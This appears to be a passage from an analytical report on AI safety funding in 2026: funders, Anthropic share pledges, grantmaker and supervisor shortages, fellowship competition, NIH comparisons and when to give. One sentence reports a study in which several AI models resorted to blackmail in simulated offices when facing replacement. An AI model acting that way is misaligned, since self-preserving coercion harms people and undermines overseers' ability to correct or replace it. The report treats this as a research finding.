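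Governments have also become important funders. By one count of public announcements up to June 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute had put $159 million into the field and ARIA, a British agency for speculative research, had put in $74 million. Programmes in Canada, the United States and Australia added about $76 million. In that count, governments overtook philanthropy around 2023, but it includes only individually announced grants and leaves out donors' yearly totals. If Good Ventures gives close to $1 billion in 2026, it will spend about three times as much in one year as all those government programmes combined.

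Nobody has a reliable total for the whole field. The *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that its figures are often best guesses and that it counts some money twice, because large funders give to smaller ones that pass it on. Investors have also put about $268 million into AI safety startups, but they expect a return. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety researchers. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps this research in-house because it has commercial value as well as public benefit.

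Some organizations are already growing quickly on this money. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does technical safety research, secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and several other funders. FAR.AI planned to expand from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train at least 20 fellows annually, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

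### What Anthropic and OpenAI shares could add

Much larger sums may come from people who own shares in AI companies. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and about half its employees take part in a programme that matches the shares they donate. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that the company expects about a fifth of its shares to go to public benefit.

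Very little of this is money that a charity could spend today:

| Source | Amount | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical safety, 2025 | Over $140 million | Grants made |
| Good Ventures, all AI work, 2026 | About $1 billion | Forecast of grants, made in May |
| Anthropic founders' share sales at the listing | About $2 billion | Cash, with no stated charitable use |
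| Anthropic employees' pledges, with company match | About $66 billion | Mostly locked up until spring 2027 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $70 billion | Company-owned shares, no timetable for giving |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | About $112 billion | Not binding, mostly locked up until late 2027 |
| OpenAI Foundation | About $130 billion | A 26% stake in OpenAI, at its 2025 value |

The Anthropic pledges and fund are valued at the listing price. Most of the details here come from *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), a Fortune report on the small print. Employees and most other holders cannot sell until mid-May 2027, 180 days after the listing, though the restriction could end earlier, once the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders may have to wait a full year to sell most of their shares. Anthropic's filing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary,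 revocable expressions" of intent, and they have not decided when they will give or to whom.

The value of the pledges also moves with the share price. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, based on a later private share price, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion. The first public trade was at $111.50, and five days later the shares closed at $81.91, below the listing price.

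Some people at Anthropic already have cash. In February 2026 the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares. At the listing each founder sold about $280 million of stock, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). If the founders applied their 80% pledge to those sales alone, they would together have nearly $1.6 billion to give away, more than Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026.

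How much will go to AI safety is unknown. Many early employees have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to wherever they will do the most good. Its favoured causes include AI safety, global health and animal welfare, and charities in those last two fields are preparing for the same donors. Anthropic's examples of what its Public Benefit Fund might do concern workers whose jobs are affected by AI. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, so, unlike a foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or publish tax returns. OpenAI's foundation also has interests other than AI safety, and has hired a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker to lead its life sciences work.

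If the founders gave even 1% of their pledge to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.1 billion. Spread over ten years, that would be almost as much each year as Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety in 2025.

Donations can also take years to reach the people who do the work. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction and lets them choose charities later. American law sets no deadline for paying the money out. These funds held more than $326 billion in 2024, and in a typical year over a third of them make no grants. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, expects AI donors to move faster because they see the technology as urgent, but he told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

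### Too few grantmakers

A field's absorptive capacity is how much new money it can spend in a given time without each dollar achieving much less. Many AI safety funders think the tightest limit on this capacity is the number of grantmakers, the people who find, judge and oversee grants.

AI safety funders rely much more than NIH does on their own staff to judge applications, and those staffs are small. In late November 2025, Coefficient Giving had three investigators for technical safety grants, which totaled more than $140 million that year, or about $47 million per investigator. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had six people working on AI grants. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team, thinks there are probably only 30 to 60 people in the world who seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

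Hazell argues that more grantmakers would mean more good grants. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled in size while its spending rose three and a half times, and he reports that the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. If that is right, the team had been short of staff time rather than good projects. In its review of 2024, the organization admitted it had been too slow to expand technical safety spending, partly because it had trouble hiring senior people. Tyler John, who used to work there, recalls promising proposals that waited too long or were turned down because nobody had time to assess them properly.

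But the claim about impact is the funder's own judgement, made within about a year of awarding many of the grants, and Hazell was arguing that more people should become grantmakers. No one has compared what the projects of 2024 and 2025 achieved. The diminishing returns at NIH are a reason for caution. Returns could well hold steady while a funder works through a backlog of good proposals, then fall. A result at $140 million a year is also weak evidence about returns at $1 billion.

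Coefficient Giving extended a hiring deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied. Asked why the many bright young people who want such jobs could not fill them, Hazell answered that grantmakers need to be fairly senior, with perhaps six or more years of work experience. 80,000 Hours stresses the ability to judge people and projects, and suggests that experience as a manager, recruiter or startup investor helps. People can get some of that experience outside AI safety, so there are more potential grantmakers than the field's small size implies, but newcomers still have to learn which research matters.

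### Too few projects to fund

More grantmakers would not help much without proposals worth funding. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving's staff write that they receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to support, such as policy work in neglected countries, security software for AI developers, and better specifications of how AI models should behave.

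This is compatible with John's account of good proposals waiting in a queue, because a funder can have more applications than it can read in established research areas and none in newer ones. Coefficient Giving has responded by spending more time working out which organizations should exist and looking for people to start them. This takes many more staff hours per dollar than judging applications. To free up staff time, Coefficient Giving closed an open call for proposals, although its staff say they would rather have done both.

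The two shortages therefore make each other worse. As the straightforward grants run out, each grantmaker has to do more work to award the next million dollars. At $47 million a year each, about 21 investigators could award $1 billion a year, but that ratio comes from a period when the team could still choose from a backlog.

Some of the new money will also be off limits to organizations that need to be independent of AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from the companies. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI had no published policy in March 2026 on donations from the companies' employees. Transformer also reports the worry that donors from the industry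 will prefer groups that do not threaten it. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

### Dependence on one funder

According to Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, Good Ventures provided more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety at the start of 2025, and many organizations got around 80% of their budgets from it. Its share may have risen since, given how much it planned to spend in 2026.

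When one donor is that large, work it doesn't fund tends to go short of money. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Todd described several kinds of work that Good Ventures had stopped funding or could not fund. It had withdrawn from many Republican-leaning think tanks, from research on whether AI systems might be sentient, and from groups linked to the rationalist community, where much early thinking about AI risk took place. Foundations can't contribute to political campaigns. More than 20 think tanks outside the United States were also wary of taking money from an American organization because they might appear to be under its influence. Each of these decisions may have been sensible, but an applicant whom Good Ventures rejects has fewer other funders to approach than a scientist whom NIH turns down.

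In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving asked other donors to support work that it could not. It has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. The estimate is also meant to attract donors, but it makes sense if they can pay for things that Good Ventures can't.

Anthropic's employees could reduce the field's dependence on one set of decisions, provided they do not simply hand their money to Coefficient Giving, which offers to manage donations of more than $250,000 a year. Alexander Berger, who runs it, says it may grow a lot but does not expect it to play an "overwhelmingly dominant role". New donors would do less to protect the field from a fall in AI share prices. Most of the new money would come from Anthropic or OpenAI stock, and even Moskovitz was an early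 investor in Anthropic. (He and Tuna have since moved that stake into a nonprofit.)

### The FTX Future Fund

AI safety funding has already been through one small boom and bust. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, began giving away money quickly. By August it had given about $32 million to AI safety, by one estimate, including $6.6 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control. When FTX collapsed in November, the grants stopped and some recipients had to return money.

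The Future Fund's recorded grants suggest that it less than doubled the money available, although some people in the field remember a doubling. Open Philanthropy had given $81.7 million to technical safety in 2021 alone. But people also acted on money they expected and had not yet received. One participant recalls that many people left their jobs to start AI safety organizations, and that after the collapse the field had its old budget and many more people competing for it. That person guesses that perhaps hundreds made damaging decisions they later regretted, although nobody seems to have counted. Unlike NIH's applicants after 2003, people who had relied on the Future Fund lost their funder altogether, nine months after it opened.

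Anthropic's shares are a sounder basis for giving than FTX's money was, because Anthropic has a real product and billions of dollars in revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and has written about how to prepare for these donations, told Transformer that charities would not have to return gifts from employees who earned their shares legitimately, even if the whole industry crashed. But a crash could still hurt an organization that hires staff in 2026 counting on donations in 2027.

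## Which of these effects should AI safety expect?

By 2026, AI safety was training researchers faster than it was creating junior jobs for them. This resembles biomedicine after the NIH budget doubled, but AI safety shares only some of the causes of NIH's troubles.

### More fellows than junior jobs

Most newcomers to AI safety research start with a fellowship, usually a paid programme of three or four months spent working on a project with an experienced mentor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the evidence on hiring, puts the number of people finishing research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500. The whole field had about 1,100 people in 2025. Growth of another 40% in 2026 would create about 440 new posts, and some existing posts would open up as people left.

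This comparison exaggerates the surplus. The figure of 1,100 is probably too low, some fellows complete more than one programme, and others go back to a degree or an old job. But even if the field doubled in a year, there would be about two fellows for every new post.

Few advertised AI safety jobs suit beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 openings at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026. Four of them (about 6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. Organizations fill many posts without advertising, and the count excludes the large AI companies, so the field certainly had more than four junior openings.

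AI safety is short of people who can supervise. In late 2025, MATS, one of the field's best-known fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described plenty of talented juniors and too few senior researchers to guide them. An organization with money for ten juniors but only one free supervisor cannot use most of the money, so it looks for people who can already work alone.

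Like biomedicine, AI safety has a training lag, but it comes later in a career. A fellowship takes months, while learning to direct other people's research takes years. If a field has 200 people who can supervise three juniors each, it has room for 600 juniors. Once those posts are full, a newcomer can join only when somebody leaves or becomes a supervisor, however much money donors offer.

Plenty of people are willing to mentor. MATS accepted only 27% of the people who offered to mentor in its winter 2026 programme, and a typical cohort has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. But guiding one person through a 12-week project is much less work than managing a junior employee for several years.

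So far most fellows have found work in the field. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reached a similar figure from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships. Clay calls his figure rough because he judged quickly and by eye who was working in AI safety. He also found only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Many of these alumni looked for jobs when there were fewer fellows to compete with, much as the NIH fellows Levitt traced had finished their doctorates before the surge.

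Clay found that 11% of alumni had gone on to another fellowship. This could be the start of a backlog like the one among postdocs, although two fellowships together take about six months and a postdoc takes years.

AI companies also hire many fellows. More than 200 people have joined Anthropic's own fellowship since early 2025, and the company reports that over 35% of past fellows later took full-time safety jobs there. Some fellows go into other parts of the industry. Clay estimated that 4.5% of alumni, or about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A biologist who leaves for a drug company still does useful work, but a donor worried about advanced AI may regret training someone who now helps build it.

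NIH's surplus of junior researchers arose because laboratories with new grants needed staff, regardless of how many permanent posts existed. AI safety donors choose how many fellowships to pay for, so they could match places to jobs more closely than NIH did, but the 2026 figures suggest they have not. A similar surplus in AI safety is very likely and probably exists already. It is unlikely to last for decades as it did in biomedicine, because programmes can shrink their next intake within months and people who leave have lost much less time than those who left biomedicine.

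The surplus can also coexist with unfilled jobs. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organizations struggle to find research managers, security specialists and experienced heads of operations. Many openings for generalists attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom have what the employer wants.

### Competition for places and grants

MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants for summer 2026, of whom 804 reached the final stage and 126 (5.7%) received offers. Pivotal, another fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. A rejected applicant commented on *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Winter 2026 Fellowship* that more than 3,000 people had apparently applied for 30 places.

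These rates understate people's chances of getting a place, because people apply to several programmes. If 15,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, which have 2,250 places in total, the programmes accept 3% of applications, but 15% of the people get a place.

All those applications take time. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) reports that its author spent 22 hours on a single unsuccessful application to MATS, including four on the general form. If everyone who applied for summer 2026 spent four hours on that form, they spent about 8,800 hours in total, or 70 hours for every offer.

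Selection also depends partly on chance. MATS (2026) compared earlier fellows' applications with the ratings that mentors later gave them. In three cohorts, the applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in ratings. A coding test helped predict who was admitted but not how well they did. Some of this is unavoidable, because mentors can rate only the people MATS admitted, and when those people all have high application scores, the scores can't explain much of the difference in their ratings.

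Fellows' average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, with no sign that tougher competition improved the fellows or that growth made them worse. But ratings may not measure what some people in the field value. One organizer argues that recent fellows are better at experiments but often cannot explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Someone who helps run MATS disputes this, and adds that many mentors now care mainly about research skill.

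At NIH, applications outgrew grants, so established researchers faced more competition, and those whose salaries came from grants could lose their jobs if an application failed. Most AI safety researchers outside companies and governments are also paid from grants, but grants do not yet seem scarce overall, since Coefficient Giving lacks promising applications in many areas. They would become scarce if funding rose several-fold and then stopped rising, because every organization that had grown would turn to the same few grantmakers for renewal.

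Cuts to AI safety funding would hurt new applicants less than cuts at NIH did, because charities often receive grants for only one or two years. Under the Rule of Four, a 10% cut to NIH's budget reduces the money for new grants by 40%. If all grants lasted one year, the same cut would reduce it by 10%. But existing grantees would have less protection than at NIH.

Competition to enter AI safety is already fierce, but NIH-style hypercompetition among established groups is unlikely while funding keeps growing. If funding plateaus, hypercompetition would probably appear within a year or two, though this forecast deserves only moderate confidence because no previous AI safety boom has ended that way.

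### Projects with quick results

One convinced AI safety grantmaker can probably back an odd idea more easily than an NIH panel that averages its reviewers' scores. Short projects are a more serious source of caution. A MATS fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and Anthropic's fellows spend four months working toward a public result such as a paper. Scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute pulled ahead of their peers only after four or five years.

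A fellow who spends 12 weeks on a deep question and has nothing to show for it will struggle to compete with one who has published. One MATS mentor thought most projects at a recent showcase were shallow, and pointed out that visible results help fellows' careers most, even when their mentors would rather they spent the time thinking. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 21 with getting them a mentor's reference. Only 123 people responded, and successful alumni were probably more likely to, but the answers fit the idea that people use fellowships partly to prove themselves to employers.

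Experimental work on existing AI models dominates the field. The list of organizations behind the 2025 headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), assigns each technical group to one subject:

| Subject | People in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work internally) | 122 |
| Evaluations (testing what models can and will do) | 100 |
| Safety of large language models | 82 |
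| AI security | 21 |
| AI control (limiting what untrustworthy models can do) | 11 |
| Agent foundations and other theory | 12 |
| Mixed and other subjects | About 255 |

The categories are crude and count all 40 of Anthropic's researchers on the list as interpretability, for example. Applicants have similar preferences, though. In summer 2026, 76% of MATS applicants chose its empirical track, as did 107 of the 126 people who received offers (applicants could choose more than one track). MATS accepted 6.4% of those who chose the empirical track and 5.2% of those who chose theory, so its selection explains little of the imbalance.

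Researchers have a good reason to shift away from theory, because they can now test their ideas on capable AI systems, which early theorists could not do. Their shift towards questions they can answer does not necessarily mean the field is becoming timid.

Grants do not closely match which areas people work on. By one count of public announcements, evaluations received nearly $97 million in grants, almost all of it in 2024 and 2025 and about four-fifths of it from governments. Interpretability received about $1 million in grants made specifically for it, yet the number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. AI companies employ many of the people who do this work, and investors have put money into interpretability startups, so grantmakers' preferences are only one influence on what people study.

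Critics also accuse donors of favouring work that is easy to explain and upsets nobody. One Longview fund looks for projects with a clear case that appeals to many kinds of donor, and Good Ventures has withdrawn from several controversial areas. A stronger charge is that donors avoid work that would hurt AI companies. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. According to Transformer, she has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A rejected applicant's view is weak evidence about a funder's motives, and Coefficient Giving could also have refused because it doubted that protest works.

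Companies influence the choice of topics more directly through their own training programmes. At Anthropic, mentors propose projects and fellows choose among them. OpenAI listed priority areas for its first fellowship for outside researchers, including robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. Some of the resulting work still embarrasses the industry. Anthropic's fellows tested 16 leading models in simulated offices and found that models from several companies resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement.

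Crowding could add to the concentration. By one count, the number of AI safety papers grew nearly elevenfold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. By Chu and Evans's more cautious estimate, growth on this scale makes the ranking of a field's most-cited papers only slightly more stable. Their method also suits large, established fields better than a field as young as AI safety.

AI safety will probably keep leaning towards short experiments on current models. The evidence supports moderate confidence in this prediction, but much less confidence that the focus on short experiments is harmful. Short experiments may be the right choice if powerful AI arrives within a few years, but a poor one if the hardest problems need a decade of thought.

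### Charities on short grants

Universities suffered after 2003 because they had borrowed to build laboratories and filled them with people whose salaries depended on grants. AI safety groups mostly need offices and computers, so they have less reason to borrow. But a charity has no tuition fees or hospital income to fall back on when a grant ends. MATS wrote in its report on the interviews that without Coefficient Giving and two other funders, it could not run its upcoming programmes or keep some of its staff.

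Suppose a charity spends $6 million a year, receives 80% of it from one funder and keeps six months' spending in reserve. If the funder halves its grant, the charity falls $2.4 million short each year, and its reserve lasts 15 months. If the funder stops giving, the reserve lasts seven and a half months. A university that loses grants on this scale can close some laboratories and still pay its tenured professors.

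Rapid growth can also strain an organization while its funding lasts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes employers who must choose between committed junior candidates and experienced managers with little interest in AI safety. Without a capable head of operations, a group may be unable to hire more researchers even when it can pay them. Leadership roles also tend to go to researchers, because the usual route into the field selects for research ability. Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has measured how often AI safety groups fail or why.

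If funding fell sharply, AI safety charities would probably close faster than university laboratories did and leave smaller debts. Confidence in this is moderate, because a charity with a three-year grant or large reserves could outlast many laboratories.

### Buying computing power instead of hiring trainees

A biology laboratory that received more money during the NIH doubling spent most of it on people. An AI safety group can instead buy computing power, or pay for AI systems that write code and run experiments. This spending doesn't add researchers who will need jobs when the money runs out. This is the largest difference between the two fields, and it could weaken every effect that begins with hiring.

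The MATS fellowship is already budgeting more for computing. In summer 2026, it gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget for 12 weeks. For winter 2027, it offers a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. The computing budget has gone from less than the stipend to as much as two and a half times it. But each computing budget is still tied to a fellow, so MATS is funding computing along with trainees rather than in place of them.

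Replacing trainees requires AI that can plan research as well as write code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, giving 20 AI models and 24 human experts the same budgets. A separate coding agent ran the models' experiments, so the scores reflected how well each model chose experiments and interpreted the results. With a budget of 40 hours on one chip, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, outperformed the expert baseline. The best AI agent cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts. The models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

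The test leaves out some of the hardest parts of research. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves, each problem ran on a single chip, and the answers were easy to check. The models made progress by tuning known methods rather than finding new ones.

Models are weaker at judging which safety research is worth doing. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, reached 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People find the task hard too, and researchers agreed with their colleagues only 53% of the time before they discussed their scores and set aside the ones they were unsure of.

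*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models chose broad directions similar to the scientists' but did much worse at choosing specific approaches. The comparison is an imperfect measure of quality, because an idea nobody pursued in 2026 may still be good.

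AI labour could also make the surplus of trainees worse. MATS interviewees expected demand for junior technical staff to fall within two to five years. Experienced engineers can spot and correct an AI system's poor work, which juniors often accept. Someone who starts training in 2026 may therefore find fewer junior posts even if funding keeps rising. If organizations stop hiring juniors altogether, their existing shortage of supervisors will later get worse.

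AI safety will probably be able to spend much more without hiring people in proportion. How much good research the money will buy is far less certain, because people still have to choose the problems and check the results. If models learn to do both reliably, the NIH doubling will be a much weaker precedent.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

NIH is funded by taxes, so a fall in drug companies' shares does not directly cut its budget, but much of the new money people in AI safety hope for is in the shares of AI companies. Anthropic's shares lost 27% of their value between the first public trade and the close five days later. NIH's budget lost 11% of its purchasing power over the four years after the doubling. Grants should swing less than share prices, since a donor with billions can keep giving through a bad year. Still, donors whose fortunes shrink may delay their gifts.

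A crash in share prices could hurt fellows by reducing grants and, at the same time, jobs at AI companies, which are major employers of safety researchers. Biomedical graduates had a similar experience around 2010, when drug companies were laying off staff while NIH's budget was flat, though those two problems were largely separate.

AI companies should be most valuable when the technology is advancing quickly and many people are using it. Safety work is also most urgent then, so one advantage of the link between AI shares and donations is that donors would have the most to give when it was most needed. The argument fails if competition drives down the companies' profits while their models keep improving.

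Donors' shares may also influence what they support. Rules that slowed AI development could reduce the wealth that pays for safety work. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers of its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do these reviews. A reviewer that depended on those donations would have a conflict of interest even if it owned no shares.

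There is some evidence on the other side, since people with a stake in AI do pay for efforts to regulate it. By March 2026 Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to four political campaigns. It is less clear that such donors would pay for efforts to stop AI, and Transformer thought PauseAI unlikely to receive much of the new money.

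If the pledges turn into grants, the field will almost certainly become more exposed to AI share prices, but nobody can say when prices will fall or by how much. New donors will probably favour work that AI companies find acceptable, though the evidence so far is mainly incentives and a few people's complaints.

### The effects compared

| Effect | Cause at NIH | Position in AI safety | Judgement | Confidence |
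|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus trainees | Grants paid for trainees regardless of later posts | Over 2,000 fellows a year and too few supervisors | Probably here already, but shorter-lived | High that it exists, moderate that it will be brief |
| Hypercompetition | Applications outgrew grants | Fellowship places are scarce, but grants are not yet | Severe for newcomers, and for others after a plateau | High for newcomers, moderate for others |
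| Safe projects | Scarce money, cautious panels and strict renewals | Short projects and a few dominant funders | A continued lean towards quick experiments | Moderate, but low on how much harm it does |
| Strained institutions | Borrowing, new buildings and soft money | Less need to borrow, but heavy reliance on short grants | Faster closures with smaller debts | Moderate |
| Hiring in step with funding | Most research needed more staff | Computing power and AI labour can do some of the work | A weaker hiring boom, with fewer junior posts | Fairly high on spending, low on the quality of the research |
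| Exposure to share prices | None, because taxes paid for NIH | Pledges consist largely of AI shares | Grants and company jobs could fall together | High on the exposure, low on timing |

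## When is fast spending worth its costs, and how can they be reduced?

The advice to grow slowly assumes that research will be worth as much in ten years as it is now. Some AI safety donors doubt this, because they expect the most important decisions about advanced AI to be made within a few years. A deadline strengthens the case for spending quickly, but if it is close enough, it weakens the case for hiring and training new people, which most surges pay for.

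### What a deadline changes

In the earlier example, a field of 1,000 researchers doubles in either five years or twenty. By the end of year five, the faster doubling has produced 8,000 researcher-years of work and the slower one 5,750. Over twenty years, the totals are 38,000 and 30,500.

The fast route produces more, but it also costs more. A donor on the slow route still has enough money at the end of year five to fund another 2,250 researcher-years. If research is worth as much later as it is now, slow growth is better, because the donor loses nothing by waiting and saves on adjustment costs. If research has no value after year five, neither does the leftover money, and fast growth is better unless adjustment costs use up its lead of 2,250 researcher-years.

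Much of the cost of growing is time that experienced people spend recruiting and training, so it makes sense to count it in researcher-years too. Suppose the total cost rises with the square of the number of researchers added each year, and each added researcher costs one researcher-year when the field adds 200 a year. (Hamermesh and Pfann's tentative upper figure for an average worker was a year's pay.) When the field adds only 50 a year, each one costs a quarter of a researcher-year. The table also shows a steeper case, in which each one costs three researcher-years when the field adds 200 a year.

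| Deadline | Fast route, lower cost | Slow route, lower cost | Fast route, higher cost | Slow route, higher cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,000 | 1,038 | 600 | 1,013 |
| 2 years | 2,200 | 2,125 | 1,400 | 2,075 |
| 5 years | 7,000 | 5,688 | 5,000 | 5,563 |
| 20 years | 37,000 | 30,250 | 35,000 | 29,750 |

The figures are researcher-years of work done by the deadline, minus adjustment costs. At the lower adjustment cost, fast growth yields more work than slow growth if the deadline is at least two years away. At the higher cost, slow growth still yields more with a five-year deadline. The two yield the same amount over five years if the adjustment cost at the fast pace is about 2.4 researcher-years per added researcher. A very close deadline weakens the case for hiring, because newcomers take up their colleagues' time before they contribute much.

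Research may also lose value gradually instead of all at once. At the lower cost, the fast route is better if a researcher-year in the first five years is worth more than about 1.7 later ones. This assumes that the slow donor can spend the savings later without further adjustment costs. If those savings grow tenfold first, early work has to be worth about 17 times as much as later work. At the higher cost, the fast route produces less early work, so it is worse however valuable that work is.

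All these figures assume that trained people are available. If training takes five years and the field can't recruit from outside, only 250 people finish during the first five years, just enough to replace those who leave, so the field stays at 1,000 however much donors spend. If training takes two years, growth starts in year three, and the fast route's lead at year five shrinks from 2,250 researcher-years to 900, before adjustment costs. A field that needs to grow quickly therefore depends on people who already have most of the skills, as COVID-19 research did.

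### How close is the deadline?

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also see a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing AI about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

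Such forecasts can change within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group, reported that one forecaster had moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Under the group's most aggressive forecast in August, the acceleration that METR's November report implied had less than a 4% chance of happening. A donor who bases a ten-year plan on one forecast will probably have to revise it.

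If the 2027 forecast is right, most people who start training now will finish too late to do much. Donors would then do better to fund computing power, researchers already at work, or efforts to win the pause or slowdown that Lifland and colleagues call for.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit its effects on society. They see a widening gap between tasks whose answers are easy to check and open-ended work. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They want institutions to be reformed and society to become better able to withstand harm from AI, and they are founding a nonprofit to study both.

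The two forecasts are partly compatible, because AI could take over research at one company in 2027 while courts, hospitals and governments take much longer to adapt. Helping those institutions adapt requires organizations that last, and a funding boom that ended in closures would destroy the trust those organizations had built.

Some work is useful whichever forecast is right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that research aimed at the next few years also builds a community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer. The value of other work depends more on timing. Detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if time is short, while building a strong AI safety field in China is more valuable if there is more time. But building that field would probably take many years, which is a reason not to put it off.

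### Give now or wait?

Forethought, a research group, has also made the best-known case for waiting. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson discuss why donors might spend most of their money during an intelligence explosion, when AI would rapidly speed up its own development. They think investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. In *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss spending the money on AI labour then. If they are right, funders would have to train people before AI researchers arrive but could still spend money afterwards.

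*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) is a reply from Manifund, a platform that helps donors fund projects. It reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give away 5% of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund's figure is 30 to 50%.

Even the lower figure would mean a surge. Giving away 5% of the Anthropic founders' $112 billion pledge over three years would come to about $1.9 billion a year, nearly twice what Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026. Giving away 30 to 50% would come to $11 billion to $19 billion a year. AI safety would get only part of that, but both sides in this debate expect the field to get much more money than it has now.

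Carol N's main argument is that a donor's impact depends on their share of total funding. A donor who gives $1 billion this year might provide half of all funding. If they wait until their $1 billion has grown to $10 billion, other people's AI stock will have grown too, and the gift might be 1% of a trillion dollars a year. If every doubling of total funding does an equal amount of good, the early gift does about 70 times as much good as the late one. If each dollar does the same good regardless of the total, the late gift does ten times as much.

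At NIH, returns fell as laboratories got more money. Nobody knows how quickly returns would fall if donors could buy capable AI labour without having to train anyone, and MacAskill's case depends largely on the answer.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a comment on Carol N's post, objects that money will matter far less by then. He argues that either people will already be dead or have lost control, or they will be winning and funding will be plentiful. Carol N attributes the disagreement to MacAskill's belief that the futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in quality, which would mean that money spent late could still improve a great deal.

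Estimates of the best rate of spending differ, and they depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year on reducing risks from AI, and up to 35% in some cases. It estimated actual spending at 3% at most. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* used another model, in which the best rate never exceeded 5%, even if advanced AI was expected soon.

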